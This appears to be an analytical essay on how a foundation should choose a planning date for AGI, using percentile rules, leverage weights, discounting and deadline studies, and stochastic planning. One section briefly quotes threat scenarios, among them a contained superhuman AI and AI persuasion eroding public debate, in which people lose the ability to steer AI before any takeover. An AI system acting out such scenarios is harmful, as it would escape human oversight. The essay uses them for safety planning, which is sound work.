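Grant officers with different forecasts may be able to agree on what to fund without choosing a date, by asking what probability would change the decision. Suppose a quick grant is worth 1 unit whenever AGI arrives, while a three-year training programme is worth 2 units if AGI arrives after the first students graduate and nothing if it arrives before. If p is the chance that AGI arrives before they graduate, the programme's expected value is 2(1 − p), which is more than 1 as long as p is below 50%. Two officers who put p at 45% and 20% should therefore both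 back the programme. Two who put it at 60% and 15% disagree about what to fund, and adopting 2028 as the planning date would hide that disagreement without resolving it.

### Plans for a world like today's

The commenter who favours early arrival argues that work is easier to aim at a near date because less will have changed by then. The foundation head can list the companies likely to lead in 2028 and find out which of their teams would use a new test. For 2035, she would have to guess the companies and the kind of AI they were building. The commenter also expects people to think better in "near mode", the concrete way they think about next month, than in the abstract way they think about the distant future.

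If the commenter is right, an hour spent planning for 2028 is more productive than an hour spent planning for 2035. But a detailed plan can be wrong. The foundation might spend a year building a relationship with one government official, who then leaves when the presidential term ends in January 2029. A year that is easy to imagine can also seem more likely than it is, or more deserving of money.

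Some preparations don't require knowing much about the world they are for. Trained researchers, savings and a trusted organisation would be useful under many different presidents and with many kinds of AI. This is why Ord recommends being less keen on approaches tailored to today's world. The foundation head knows little about 2035, which limits what she can usefully prepare for it but doesn't make that date less likely.

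### Why work might count for more if AGI comes soon

Leverage is how much a given amount of work changes the outcome if the event comes at a given time. A planner who cares about results should give extra weight to dates where her work has more leverage. This is the most important argument for a near date, because it could justify planning on 2028 even to someone who thinks 2028 is unlikely.

The commenter thinks work has more leverage if AGI arrives early, partly because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. How much this matters depends on how quickly the value of extra work falls as the total grows. Suppose the benefit of safety research grows with the logarithm of the total amount done, so that one more researcher-year adds a benefit of about 1 divided by that total. If researchers will have put in 5,000 researcher-years by 2028 and 20,000 by 2035, an extra one adds four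 times as much if AGI comes in 2028 as it does if AGI comes in 2035.

This is different from the claim that the field is neglected today. Ord accepts that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and thinks that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. But that is a reason to start work now, whatever date the work is for. It also supports the training programme, since a field with few people has the most to gain from training more.

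The commenter's other main reason is that early arrival is riskier, and that most kinds of work achieve more when the risk is higher. The reply acknowledges that this depends on how large one thinks the risk is and on which kinds of work are best. A simple model shows why. Suppose each unit of work cuts the odds of disaster by the same small proportion. If r is the probability of disaster, the reduction in that probability is then proportional to r(1 − r):

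| Probability of disaster | r(1 − r) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

Work to prevent a disaster has nearly three times as much leverage when the risk is 50% as when it is 10%, but at 95% it has only about a fifth as much as at 50%. Someone who thinks AGI in 2028 would very probably end in disaster, whatever anyone did, therefore has a reason to work on scenarios where AGI arrives later and there is more hope of avoiding disaster.

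Another commenter raised a version of this problem about alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The commenter argued that the sooner AGI comes, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time, so alignment work looks less attractive and more effort should go into delaying AI. An early date might then have high leverage for people trying to slow AI down but low leverage for alignment researchers.

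### Putting numbers on leverage

A planner can find the planning weight of each period by multiplying the probability of arrival in that period by the leverage of work in that case, then scaling the results to add up to 100%.

The reply gives a 25% chance of arrival within two and a half years, a 25% chance between then and five years, and a 50% chance of later or never. It gives no figures for leverage, so this example assumes that work counts for 3 in the first period, 2 in the second and 1 in the last. Multiplying each chance by its leverage gives 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.75. Dividing each product by that total gives the second row of this table.

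| | Within 2.5 years | 2.5 to 5 years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Planning weight, leverage 3, 2 and 1 | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Planning weight, leverage 1, 1 and 2 | 17% | 17% | 67% |

Both rows use the same probabilities. With the first set of leverage figures, the earliest period gets the most weight, even though arrival then is only half as likely as arrival later or never. With the second set, the last period gets two-thirds of the weight.

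The second set is plausible, because the commenter's favourite counterargument leads to something like it. The counterargument is that perhaps a large share of the work should go into "better futures", the field's term for making the future as good as possible if humanity gets through AGI safely, as opposed to preventing a catastrophe. That work might have more leverage if AGI is late. The commenter doesn't currently accept either step but is very uncertain.

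With the reply's odds, the first and last periods get equal weight if work has twice as much leverage in the first. The case for a near date therefore depends on whether the true ratio is above two, and nobody has measured it. The leverage figure for the last period must also average in the possibility that AGI never arrives, in which case most work on AGI achieves nothing.

The required ratio also depends on the forecast. Ord gives transformative AI about a 10% chance within three years and 20% within five, which leaves 80% for later or never. If leverage in these three periods is 3, 2 and 1, their weights on his odds are 23%, 15% and 62%. Work in the first period would need eight times the leverage of work in the last for the two periods to have equal weight. Ord is forecasting a different event, so the two sets of odds don't conflict directly, but someone who shares his view needs much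 stronger evidence about leverage before planning on a near date.

Measuring leverage starts with finding out how many people already work on each case, and even that is disputed. Ord thinks the people who work on AI risk are already hedging strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it, though he admits that it is hard to know everything they are doing. The commenter who wants to delay AI disagrees, arguing that many people study problems other than alignment on the assumption that AGI is far off, and that almost none of their reports cover how to solve those problems if it comes soon.

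Both could be right about different people. Those working on alignment might already be planning mostly for early dates, while those working on, say, how to share the wealth from AI assume they have decades. If so, a single leverage figure for the whole field would be wrong for both groups, and the foundation head would need a separate figure for each kind of grant.

### If AGI turns out to be late

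The last argument is that it is safer to plan for a date that turns out to be too early than for one that turns out to be too late. The commenter expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful in most areas if AGI is late, and to do little harm in the meantime. Work aimed at late arrival is usually less useful if AGI comes early. The foundation's choices fit this pattern, since a test for deceptive models that is ready in 2028 might still be useful in 2035, while a training programme that has no graduates by 2028 can't help anyone that year.

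The planning weights determine how much of its value near-term work must keep if AGI arrives later. Suppose a quick grant is worth 1 if AGI arrives within two and a half years and t if it arrives later, while the training programme is worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If w is the planning weight of the first period, the quick grant is better when w + (1 − w)t is greater than 1 − w. With the 43% weight from the table, the grant must keep more than about a quarter of its value to be better. With the 17% weight, it must keep more than about four-fifths. The argument from usefulness therefore still requires an estimate of leverage, though it reduces the need for a high one.

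It also conflicts with the argument for specific plans. The more closely the foundation fits a project to the companies and officials of 2028, the less of it is likely to be useful in 2035. Some specific work would still be useful then, such as a technical test that also works on later models, but a campaign to persuade one company's current managers probably wouldn't be.

Another commenter doubted that planning for early arrival does so little harm. They argued that Anthropic and others push the technology forward because they think AGI could come soon and that they need to be among the leaders to make it safe. If so, acting on a near date could bring AGI sooner. Someone else objected that AI companies exist to build AGI and would do so regardless of their stated reasons. The first commenter replied that the same reasoning also persuades outsiders to support and fund those companies. Nobody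 in the exchange had evidence of how much the reasoning had sped up AI development, but the foundation head should take the worry seriously if a quick grant would help a company build more capable AI.

Some resources can also be used only once. One commenter pointed out that a student who gives up a career to influence AI in the next two years can do so only once. The results might still be useful in 2035, but the student would then have no degree and perhaps no savings to support further work.

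### Do people care more about an event with a date?

People who name a year often hope it will make others act. "AGI in 2028" sounds more urgent than "AGI at some point in the coming decades". Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people treat a date differently from a length of time, though they have not tested planning dates for AGI.

Most of these experiments concern discounting, people's tendency to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005) asked 90 students at the London School of Economics to choose between a smaller sum of money and a larger, later one. In one question, some students could have £370 on 26 September 2003 or £450 on 25 June 2004. Others saw the same waits given as 4 and 13 months, or as 17 and 56 weeks.

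The change of wording had a very large effect. Students who saw dates chose the larger, later sum 59% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw months and 19% for those who saw weeks. To check that this wasn't because the money was imaginary, the researchers asked another 60 students and paid two of them what they had chosen. The gap between dates and months widened, with students choosing the later sum 65% of the time when they saw dates and 22% when they saw months.

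LeBoeuf (2006), in *Discount Rates for Time versus Dates*, found the same pattern in six experiments with consumers. People demanded more money to put off receiving income when they read the length of the delay than when they read its end date. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, cite two reviews and write that other researchers have replicated the effect many times.

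Bröder and Krauß also tested one explanation, that a date feels nearer than a delay of the same length. They gave 140 people six seconds to say which of two periods was shorter, for example "21 days" or the time until "January 29". On average, a date 100 days away felt about as far off as a delay of 83 days. Participants might have preferred to pick the date, so in a second study, with 80 people, the researchers asked half of them for the longer period instead. The date still felt nearer, but the gap was smaller, with a date 100 days away feeling like a delay of 93 days.

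The longest wait in these studies was under a year, so applying their proportions to AGI is a big assumption. If they did hold, a planning date 26 months away would feel like one 22 to 24 months away, which is too small a change to make a complacent organisation act urgently. Dates can also feel further away than they are. LeBoeuf told WashU, her university, in *Timing is everything* (2022) that she became interested in the subject in 1999, when the year 2000 seemed very far off although it was only a couple of months away.

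The discounting experiments give even less support to *near* dates. The dates made people more willing to wait for something better. If that carries over to the foundation, writing "first graduates in September 2029" should make the board more patient with the training programme, which a 2028 planning date would eliminate.

The effect may also disappear in practice. In another experiment, Read and colleagues showed some students both the date and the number of months. These students chose the larger, later sum 21% of the time, compared with 19% for those who saw only months and 40% for those who saw only dates. Anyone who plans on the end of 2028 is like the students who saw both, because they also know roughly how long that leaves. People who worry about AGI often talk about how many years they have.

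### Do deadlines improve the work?

Choosing between sums of money takes no effort, so a better test is whether dates help people finish things. For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence that they do was *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In its proofreading study, 60 people had three weeks to correct three documents containing 100 errors each. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. A third had to hand in one document a week, a third chose their own deadlines, and a third had only the final deadline.

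People with weekly deadlines reportedly corrected 136 errors on average, against 71 for people with only a final deadline. That gap is 2.5 standard deviations, larger than the height difference between men and women. If the gap were real, it would be a strong argument for breaking any long plan into dated steps.

It doesn't appear to be real. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026. Two days earlier, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson had published an analysis of the original data file, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026). In the group with only a final deadline, the number of errors found by 18 of the 20 people exactly matched another participant's count on all three documents. People who said they liked the task were no more likely to say it was interesting. Only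 12% of people's estimates of the minutes they had spent were round numbers, although people normally round such guesses.

Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had fabricated the data or severely tampered with them, and they found signs of manipulation in the paper's other main study. Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, found the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. Ariely has said the data cannot be trusted and he doesn't know how this happened.

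The failure to repeat the result matters more for planners, because it would count against the claim even if the original data had been sound. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) reports a rerun of the proofreading study with 124 people and twice the pay. The type of deadline made no detectable difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned, and it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in each. A nearly identical run with 120 people the year before gave much the same result.

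Many people gave up, and even the group with weekly deadlines, which had the best record, handed in only 52% of the documents. Scores vary a lot when half the work is missing, so a small benefit may have been hidden, but a benefit anywhere near the size of the original one would have been obvious.

Deadlines can even make things worse. Hyndman and Bisin describe an earlier experiment by Burger and colleagues, who offered people $95 for logging 75 hours of study over five weeks. Over 60% of those with only the final deadline finished, compared with about 40% of those who also had to reach weekly targets. In Bisin and Hyndman's own 2020 experiment, people with strict deadlines put off the work until the last moment, underestimated how hard it was and ran out of time.

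Their explanation is that a deadline prevents people from doing the task later, when it might be easier. A student who is ill in the second week can catch up in the fourth if nothing was due in the second. Similarly, if the foundation committed its whole budget to work that must finish by 2028, it could not pay for a better idea that someone had in 2029.

People like deadlines anyway. In the replication, about nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines chose binding ones for each document, even though being late would cost them money. Wertenbroch points out that this part of the original idea, that people want to commit themselves in advance, has held up. The popularity of planning dates is therefore weak evidence that they work.

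### From weeks in a laboratory to years in an institution

These results apply only partly to a foundation or a government department. The deadline experiments lasted three to five weeks, and the participants worked alone on tasks someone else had chosen. The longest wait in Read and colleagues' experiments was five years, about as long as a near-term AGI plan, but the students only had to tick a box.

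An institution can make a date binding in ways that a student with a proofreading task can't. It can write the date into contracts, end a budget on it or hold a manager accountable for it. The date may also stop binding if the manager leaves or a new board that never agreed to it takes over. Either enforcement or turnover could easily matter more than how an individual reacts to seeing a date on a page.

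The larger difference is that everyone in these experiments knew when the money or the deadline would come. Someone who plans on 2028 and her staff all know that the date may be wrong by decades. The staff won't lose anything on 1 January 2029 just because AGI has not arrived, so the date may put less pressure on them than a real deadline. But if AGI does come in 2028, finishing the work a few days late would have worse consequences than the small fine in the experiments.

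A planning date also affects which tasks people choose, and none of these experiments tested that. A better experiment would give teams a budget and a project that ends at a random time between one month and two years after it starts. Half the teams would plan on a stated early date, and the other half would work from the full range of probabilities. The researchers could then compare what each team had ready when its project stopped, including teams whose projects ran well past the early date.

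Until someone runs an experiment like that, the foundation head has better reason to use dates for choosing and ordering her grants than for motivating the people who receive them. Hyndman and Bisin did find that interim deadlines get people to finish some tasks sooner, though the work is no better overall. If she asks for a first result by mid-2027, she may find out earlier that a project is in trouble, while she still has money to spend on something else.

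## Which date should a planner choose?

The foundation keeps its grantees' unpublished research on ordinary office computers. Its head wants to move the files to a system that a very capable AI would struggle to break into, and to finish before AGI arrives. If she finishes early, the foundation pays for protection it doesn't need yet, which also slows everyone's work. If she finishes late, thieves have time to take the files. She can't be sure of avoiding both errors, so the right date depends on how much harm each would do.

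### Balancing early against late

Let d be the date when the upgrade is ready and T the date when AGI arrives. The planner loses u for each year the upgrade is late and o for each year it is early. For example, she loses 2u if AGI arrives two years before the upgrade is ready, and 3o if AGI arrives three years after.

Now suppose she postpones d by a short time h. There is a probability F(d) that AGI has already arrived, in which case the delay costs her another u × h. Otherwise she saves o × h. She should keep postponing while the average saving exceeds the average cost, and stop when they are equal. Since h appears on both sides, it cancels:

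u × F(d) = o × (1 − F(d))

F(d) = o / (u + o)

The best planning date is therefore a percentile date, and the two costs determine which one. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, credits the result to textbooks from the 1960s. Shops use the same rule to order stock that won't keep. A newspaper seller who loses $2 on each missed sale and $5 on each unsold copy should order the number of copies that gives her a 2 in 7 chance of meeting all the demand. In experiments, people playing the seller tend to order too close to the average demand, so a planner may also choose a date too close to the middle of her forecast.

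If the two errors are equally bad, the fraction is one half and she should plan on the median, which is about 2030 on Kokotajlo's distribution. If being a year late is four times as bad as being a year early, the fraction is one fifth and she should plan on the 20th percentile, which falls between 2027 and 2028. The table adds other ratios, and Ord's distribution for comparison. Both distributions come from Forethought.

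| Cost of a year late | Chance of arrival by the planning date | Planning date on Kokotajlo's distribution | Planning date on Ord's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times a year early | 10% | 2027 | 2029 |
| 4 times | 20% | Between 2027 and 2028 | 2031 |
| Twice | 33% | 2029 | Between 2031 and 2038 |
| The same | 50% | 2030 | 2038 |
| One third | 75% | End of 2036 | After 2038 |

The medians of Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are eight years apart. But someone who shares Ord's forecast and worries more about being late than early will plan on 2031, only a year after someone who shares Kokotajlo's and weighs the two errors equally. So you can't tell from two people's planning dates alone whether they agree about when AGI will come.

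Kokotajlo's forecast has moved since Ord wrote. In January 2026 his median was December 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it about a year and a half earlier, so a planner for whom being too early and being too late were equally bad would then have chosen the middle of 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August.

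The August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A planner who isn't sure of that needs a later date. If she sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay AGI by many years, her probability that AGI arrives by any near date is 70% of the published one. Her 20th percentile date is then the published 29th percentile date, because 0.2 divided by 0.7 is about 0.29.

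A planner who has already given early dates extra weight because work has more leverage there shouldn't also raise u for that reason, since that would count the same consideration twice.

### When the mode or the mean would be right

People who give a single number for their AGI timeline often don't say whether it is the mean, median or mode of their distribution. Koby Lewis raised this problem on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* He first assumed that people with "a two-year AGI timeline" meant the average. He now guesses that most mean the median, since several well-known forecasts define their dates that way. A commenter replied that he usually thinks of the mode, which tends to make timelines look shorter.

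Newspapers have confused the median and the mode. AI Futures Project complained that when Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a new forecasting model, several articles compared its output, or his new median, with the group's old mode. Part of the delay they reported therefore came from comparing two different summaries of a lopsided distribution.

Each summary is the best planning date under some assumption about how much harm a wrong date does. The mode suits a planner who loses the same amount however far off the date is. Suppose the foundation can afford to keep an emergency team on call for one calendar year. If AGI arrives in that year, the team is useful, but if it arrives a week or thirty years later, the money is wasted. The foundation should then pick the most likely year, which is 2028 on Kokotajlo's distribution.

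A planner that could pay for four years of preparation should choose the most likely four-year stretch. The years 2027 to 2030 contain at least 40% of Kokotajlo's probability, since they include everything between his 10th percentile and his median. Gneiting shows that the best single date for hit-or-miss costs is the midpoint of the most likely stretch, which approaches the mode as the stretch gets shorter. Most preparations last, so few have hit-or-miss costs. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), which covers sales forecasting, calls such costs "typically not substantively relevant".

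The mean is the best choice if the harm from being early or late grows with the square of the error. Being ten years early would then be a hundred times as bad as being one year early, and as bad as being ten years late. It's hard to think of a preparation for AGI for which this is true.

Since the mean has no finite value if AGI might never arrive, Lewis suggests that some people may average only over the cases where it does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2030, a 30% chance that it arrives in 2040 and a 10% chance that it never arrives. Her average over the first two cases is 2033. If she moves the 30% from 2040 to 2140, the average jumps to 2067, although her beliefs about the next decade haven't changed. Her median is 2030 both times. This average also excludes the possibility that the foundation is preparing for something that will never happen. If she raised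 the chance of that from 10% to 60% and kept the other two chances in proportion, the average would stay the same.

A percentile date avoids this problem because "never" counts as later than every date. The expected cost of being early is still infinite, since the foundation might pay for its security forever, but the rule depends only on the difference in expected cost between two planning dates, which is finite. Sometimes no date satisfies the rule. If the foundation head gives "never" a 60% chance and both errors cost the same, there is no median date. Postponing always saves more than it costs, so she shouldn't do the upgrade. If being late costs four times as much as being early, she should still do it by the 20th percentile date.

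Asking experts for their "best guess" doesn't tell them which summary of their uncertainty to give. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price with three forecasters. One knew exactly how the price was generated and always gave its true average. Another always said 0.05, and the third always said 5. The one who always said 0.05 narrowly won when forecasts were judged by the average size of their errors, and the one who always said 5 won when errors were measured as a share of the forecast. The expert lost both times because the true average minimizes neither measure. Gneiting advises telling forecasters how their errors will be counted or asking them for a specific summary. The foundation head should ask for a 20th percentile date if that is the one she intends to use.

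### Subtracting the lead time

A planning date says when a preparation must be ready. To find out when it must begin, she subtracts the lead time:

latest start = planning date − lead time

The security upgrade takes six months. If being late is four times as bad as being early, she should finish it by the 20th percentile of Kokotajlo's distribution, which is roughly the start of 2028. She must therefore begin by July 2027 and doesn't need to start this year.

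She is also considering a doctoral programme that takes five years from the first advertisement to the first graduates. If she weighs the errors equally and plans on the middle of 2030, the programme had to start by the middle of 2025. That date has passed, so she can only start at once or not at all, and she can't use the percentile rule to choose between them. If she starts in autumn 2026, the first students graduate in autumn 2031. On Kokotajlo's numbers, the chance that AGI has arrived by then is between 50% (his total in 2030) and 63% (his total by January 2033). The programme therefore has a 37% to 50% chance of being in time, and to be the better choice it must be worth between 2 and 2.7 times as much as a grant that produces results immediately.

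Writing a book looks much better on Ord's forecast. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, print it and find readers. He argues in Forethought that, on his own odds, a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, though he used to think it was too late for him to write another.

The foundation also pays for malaria clinics, which it would close if AGI were near so that it could spend the money on AI safety. Closing them too early would lead to deaths every year, so suppose that closing a year early does three times as much harm as closing a year late. The rule then gives the 75th percentile date, which is the end of 2036 on Kokotajlo's distribution. If closing the clinics properly takes a year, she should begin at the end of 2035. She now has three different starting dates from one forecast.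 If the foundation used 2028 for everything, it would close its clinics about nine years too soon by its own estimate.

### Which event needs the date?

So far T has been the arrival of AGI, but the foundation head really needs the last moment at which her preparation still helps. The two can be years apart, as Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. For him, the date that matters is the point of no return, when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three examples of how this could happen before AI controls anything:

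- A company has built a superhuman AI and is keeping it contained. Nobody knows how to make it safe, and competitors who don't believe in the danger will soon release their own.
- Weaker AI systems earn so much money across the economy that political opposition makes it impossible to slow them down, while safety research falls further behind.
- AI is still poor at most things but very good at persuasion, and public debate has become so tribal that governments and AI companies can no longer take the risk seriously.

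If the last useful moment comes two years before AGI, every date in the table moves two years earlier. Kokotajlo's distribution then gives 2028 instead of 2030 if being late is as bad as being early. If being late is four times as bad, it gives a date before 2027, so the six-month upgrade should already be under way. Choosing the wrong event can therefore distort a plan about as much as misjudging how bad it is to be late or early.

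In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. AI Futures Project lists that forecast in its history of his AGI medians. If the point of no return comes before AGI, his AGI median at the time should have been later than 2030, and a planner who took the forecast from that list would be applying it to the wrong event.

The choice of capability also matters. The April update defines an Automated Coder as the stage at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it was mid-2028, about a year before his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. For his colleague Eli Lifland, applying the changes AI Futures Project reported to his January figures gives a gap of about three years, from mid-2030 to mid-2033. If the foundation were training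 people to write software for safety research, the earlier milestone would be the one to plan on.

Visible effects come later still. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. During that time, companies have to release the AI, satisfy regulators and fit it to particular jobs. A labour ministry preparing for mass unemployment should plan for the end of that gap, because people will need its help when they lose their jobs. The foundation head should plan her security upgrade for the beginning, because a thief needs only the capability.

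Kokotajlo concedes that influence might fade over several years and may already have started to fade. In that case there is no single T. A test for deceptive models might keep most of its value if it is ready in 2028 but only a little if ready in 2031. The planner would need to estimate how quickly the value falls.

### Why project schedulers choose late dates

People who schedule large engineering projects often commit to a date that they have a 70% or 80% chance of meeting. This follows from the same rule that supports planning on a 20th percentile date in other cases. Here the uncertain date is the project's own completion, and the scheduler chooses what date to promise. The company pays penalties and loses the customer's trust if the work finishes after that date, and leaves money and staff idle if it finishes before.

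Let each year of overrun cost v and each year of slack cost w. The earlier argument about a short postponement still applies, so the best date to promise is the one by which the chance of completion reaches v / (v + w). This is the 80% date if a year of overrun costs four times as much as a year of slack, and the 70% date if it costs about 2.3 times as much.

The foundation head chooses an early planning date because she loses most if AGI arrives before it, whereas a bridge builder promises a late date because he loses most if the bridge is finished after it. This difference can cause confusion when a board member used to building projects asks for "the date you're 80% sure of". On Kokotajlo's distribution, the probability that AGI has arrived doesn't reach 80% until after January 2037. But the board member probably wants the date that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving after, which is about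 nine years earlier.

Both kinds of uncertainty affect the security upgrade, because its lead time might not be six months. Suppose it is equally likely to take 6 months or 18. If she assumes 6, she starts in July 2027 and finishes a year late if it takes 18. If she instead subtracts 18 months from the 20th percentile date, she should have started in July 2026. That is more cautious than she needs to be, since the chance of AGI arriving before she is ready would be under 15% and she was willing to accept 20%.

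The exact method combines the two uncertainties before applying the rule. For each possible arrival date and lead time, she works out the latest start that would have been early enough. She then picks the date by which there is a 20% chance that this latest start has passed. Here that is about January 2027, close to the date she would get by subtracting the average lead time of one year.

### Where the rule fails

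The derivation depends on each extra year of error adding the same amount of harm. But thieves may need only one chance to copy the files, in which case being a week late is as bad as being ten years late. The doctoral programme is similar if students who graduate even shortly after AGI are no use.

Suppose the planner loses K if the upgrade is late, no matter how late. Postponing it by a year saves o and risks K, so she should be ready before the chance of AGI arriving in the coming year exceeds about o/K. If K equals ten years of extra security costs, the threshold is 10%. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as giving about 10% within a year, so on that forecast she should be ready now. Ord's own forecast of 10% within three years averages only about 3% a year, so on that forecast she can wait. If K equals a hundred years of those costs, the threshold is 1%, which is below even Ord's 3%.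 She should then finish the upgrade as soon as she can, if it's worth doing at all, and has little use for a planning date.

Costs can also grow faster than the error. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), on calls to call centres, sets out a family of cost formulas with one number for how lopsided the costs are and another for how quickly they grow. The best forecast is a percentile if costs grow in proportion to the error, and an expectile if they grow with its square. An expectile balances the sizes of the possible errors as well as their chances.

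Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 and 2038, and being late is four times as bad as being early by the same amount. The percentile rule gives 2028. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best date is 2030. If the later possibility moves from 2038 to 2078, the percentile rule still gives 2028, but the squared rule gives 2038, ten years after a date that has an even chance of being right. A planner should accept that answer if the harm really does grow with the square of the error, but she should check this first, because a possible arrival in 2078 is now delaying her preparations for an equally likely one in 2028.

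When being late would be catastrophic, the planner also has to rely on probabilities that are harder to trust. If being a year late is 999 times as bad as being a year early, the planner following the rule chooses the date by which there is a 0.1% chance that AGI has arrived. No forecaster can tell 0.1% from 0.5% with any confidence, and the two dates might be years apart. Reanalysing the same survey answers moved even the 20th percentile from 2031 to 2048.

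When a planner can't decide between forecasters, she should average their probabilities for each date and then apply the rule. Kokotajlo gives 28% by January 2029, and Ord gives about 10% by some time that year. If they were forecasting the same event, their average would reach 20% in 2029. The date still depends on how much she trusts each forecaster, but averaging requires her to state this explicitly.

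The cost ratio is also a guess, and someone who already wants to plan on 2028 can choose a ratio that produces it. A planner can guard against this by calculating the ratio that a chosen date implies, u/o = (1 − F(d)) / F(d). A team that shares Kokotajlo's forecast and plans on the end of 2028, when he gives AGI a 27% chance of having arrived, is treating being ready a year late as 2.7 times as costly as being ready a year early. A team that shares Ord's forecast and plans on 2029 is treating it as nine times as costly. Either ratio could be reasonable for a security upgrade, but neither would be for closing the clinics.

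## What is lost by planning on a single date?

The percentile rule gives the foundation head a date for a job she has already decided to do, such as the security upgrade. It doesn't help her choose between projects that compete for the same money. If she looks for the best plan for a single date, she can miss one that would do better across the whole range of possible dates.

### A plan that no single date would pick

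Suppose she has one budget and thinks AGI will arrive in 2028 (30% probability), 2033 (40%) or 2038 (30%). She can spend everything on a sprint of quick grants, a medium plan built around the three-year training programme, or a long plan to found a new research field. She can also divide the money among all three. The benefits in the table are invented.

| Plan | AGI in 2028 (30%) | AGI in 2033 (40%) | AGI in 2038 (30%) | Expected value |
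|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Medium | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Long | 0 | 3 | 14 | 5.4 |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6.9 |

The mixed plan has the highest expected value of the four, at 0.3 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.9. But she would not choose it if she planned on a single date, because it comes second for every date. She would choose the sprint for 2028, the medium plan for 2033, and the long plan for 2038.

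Trying other dates doesn't reveal the mistake. Wallace (2000), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, questions a common check in which the planner solves the problem with a best guess, then varies the guess to see whether the solution changes. If it does, she has some alternatives to test. Here she would try three dates and get three plans, none of them the mixed plan.

If she plans on 2033, she loses 6.9 − 5.6, or 1.3. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs*, named this kind of loss the value of the stochastic solution. It is the expected value of the best plan for the whole distribution, minus the expected value of the plan that would be best if every unknown took its average value, which for the date is 2033. If she knew the date in advance, she would always choose the best plan for it and expect 10.4, so a perfect forecast would be worth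 3.5. No such forecast is available, but she can gain the 1.3 by using the probabilities she already has.

The mixed plan beats the medium plan only because the first few grants of each kind go to the best applicants, so returns diminish as spending rises. If benefits rose in proportion to spending, half a sprint and half a long plan would give 5, 3.5 and 8, with an expected value of 5.3, and no division of the budget could beat the medium plan's 5.6. A planner who wants to hedge should therefore check whether half the money buys more than half the benefit.

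### When one date costs nothing

Planning on a single date does no harm if that date is likely enough. With these payoffs and the remaining probability split equally between the other two dates, the sprint is the best plan if the probability of 2028 is above 57%, the medium plan if 2033 is above 64%, and the long plan if 2038 is above 45%. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the most likely four-year presidential term has a probability of 35%.

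In some problems the loss is zero, however wide the distribution is. Economists call this certainty equivalence and credit it to Herbert Simon and Henri Theil. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) showed that when someone must act in several periods in a row, their best first action is, under certain conditions, the same as if every unknown were sure to equal its average.

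The main conditions are that losses grow with the square of the error and that actions have effects in proportion to their size. The simplest case is choosing a date d when the average arrival date is μ:

expected squared error = (d − μ)² + variance of the arrival date

A larger variance makes the planner worse off, but she can't change it, so she should set d equal to μ however large it is.

QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture with working code, shows the same thing over many periods. A decision maker tries to keep a quantity at zero while random shocks push it away. Each deviation and each correction adds a penalty equal to its square. With the lecture's numbers, the best policy is to apply a correction equal to about 52% of the current deviation, whether there are no shocks or very large ones. Doubling the size of the shocks quadruples the penalty they add.

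If preparing for AGI were like this, the foundation head could plan on the average date and lose nothing. But a training programme whose first graduates finish in autumn 2029 is worthless if AGI arrives that summer and valuable if it arrives a few years later. Its payoff jumps at a deadline, whereas a squared error changes smoothly. Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, called the conditions for the exact result "rather specific" and derived an approximate version for payoffs that change smoothly. Such an approximation is most reliable when the uncertainty is small, but Ord's 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. If AGI might never arrive, there is also no average date to plan on.

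Mathematicians have also looked for exceptions among linear problems, where costs and constraints are straight-line relations. *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* gives conditions under which using the average causes no error, and limits on the expected cost when it does. In *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs*, Birge found conditions under which a simple method that ignores chance finds the same best actions as a much more complicated one. A planner who uses a single date assumes, usually without checking, that her problem is one of these exceptions.

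### Ord's case for broad timelines

The loss in the example depends on her being unsure of the date. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord gives two reasons why everyone should be unsure.

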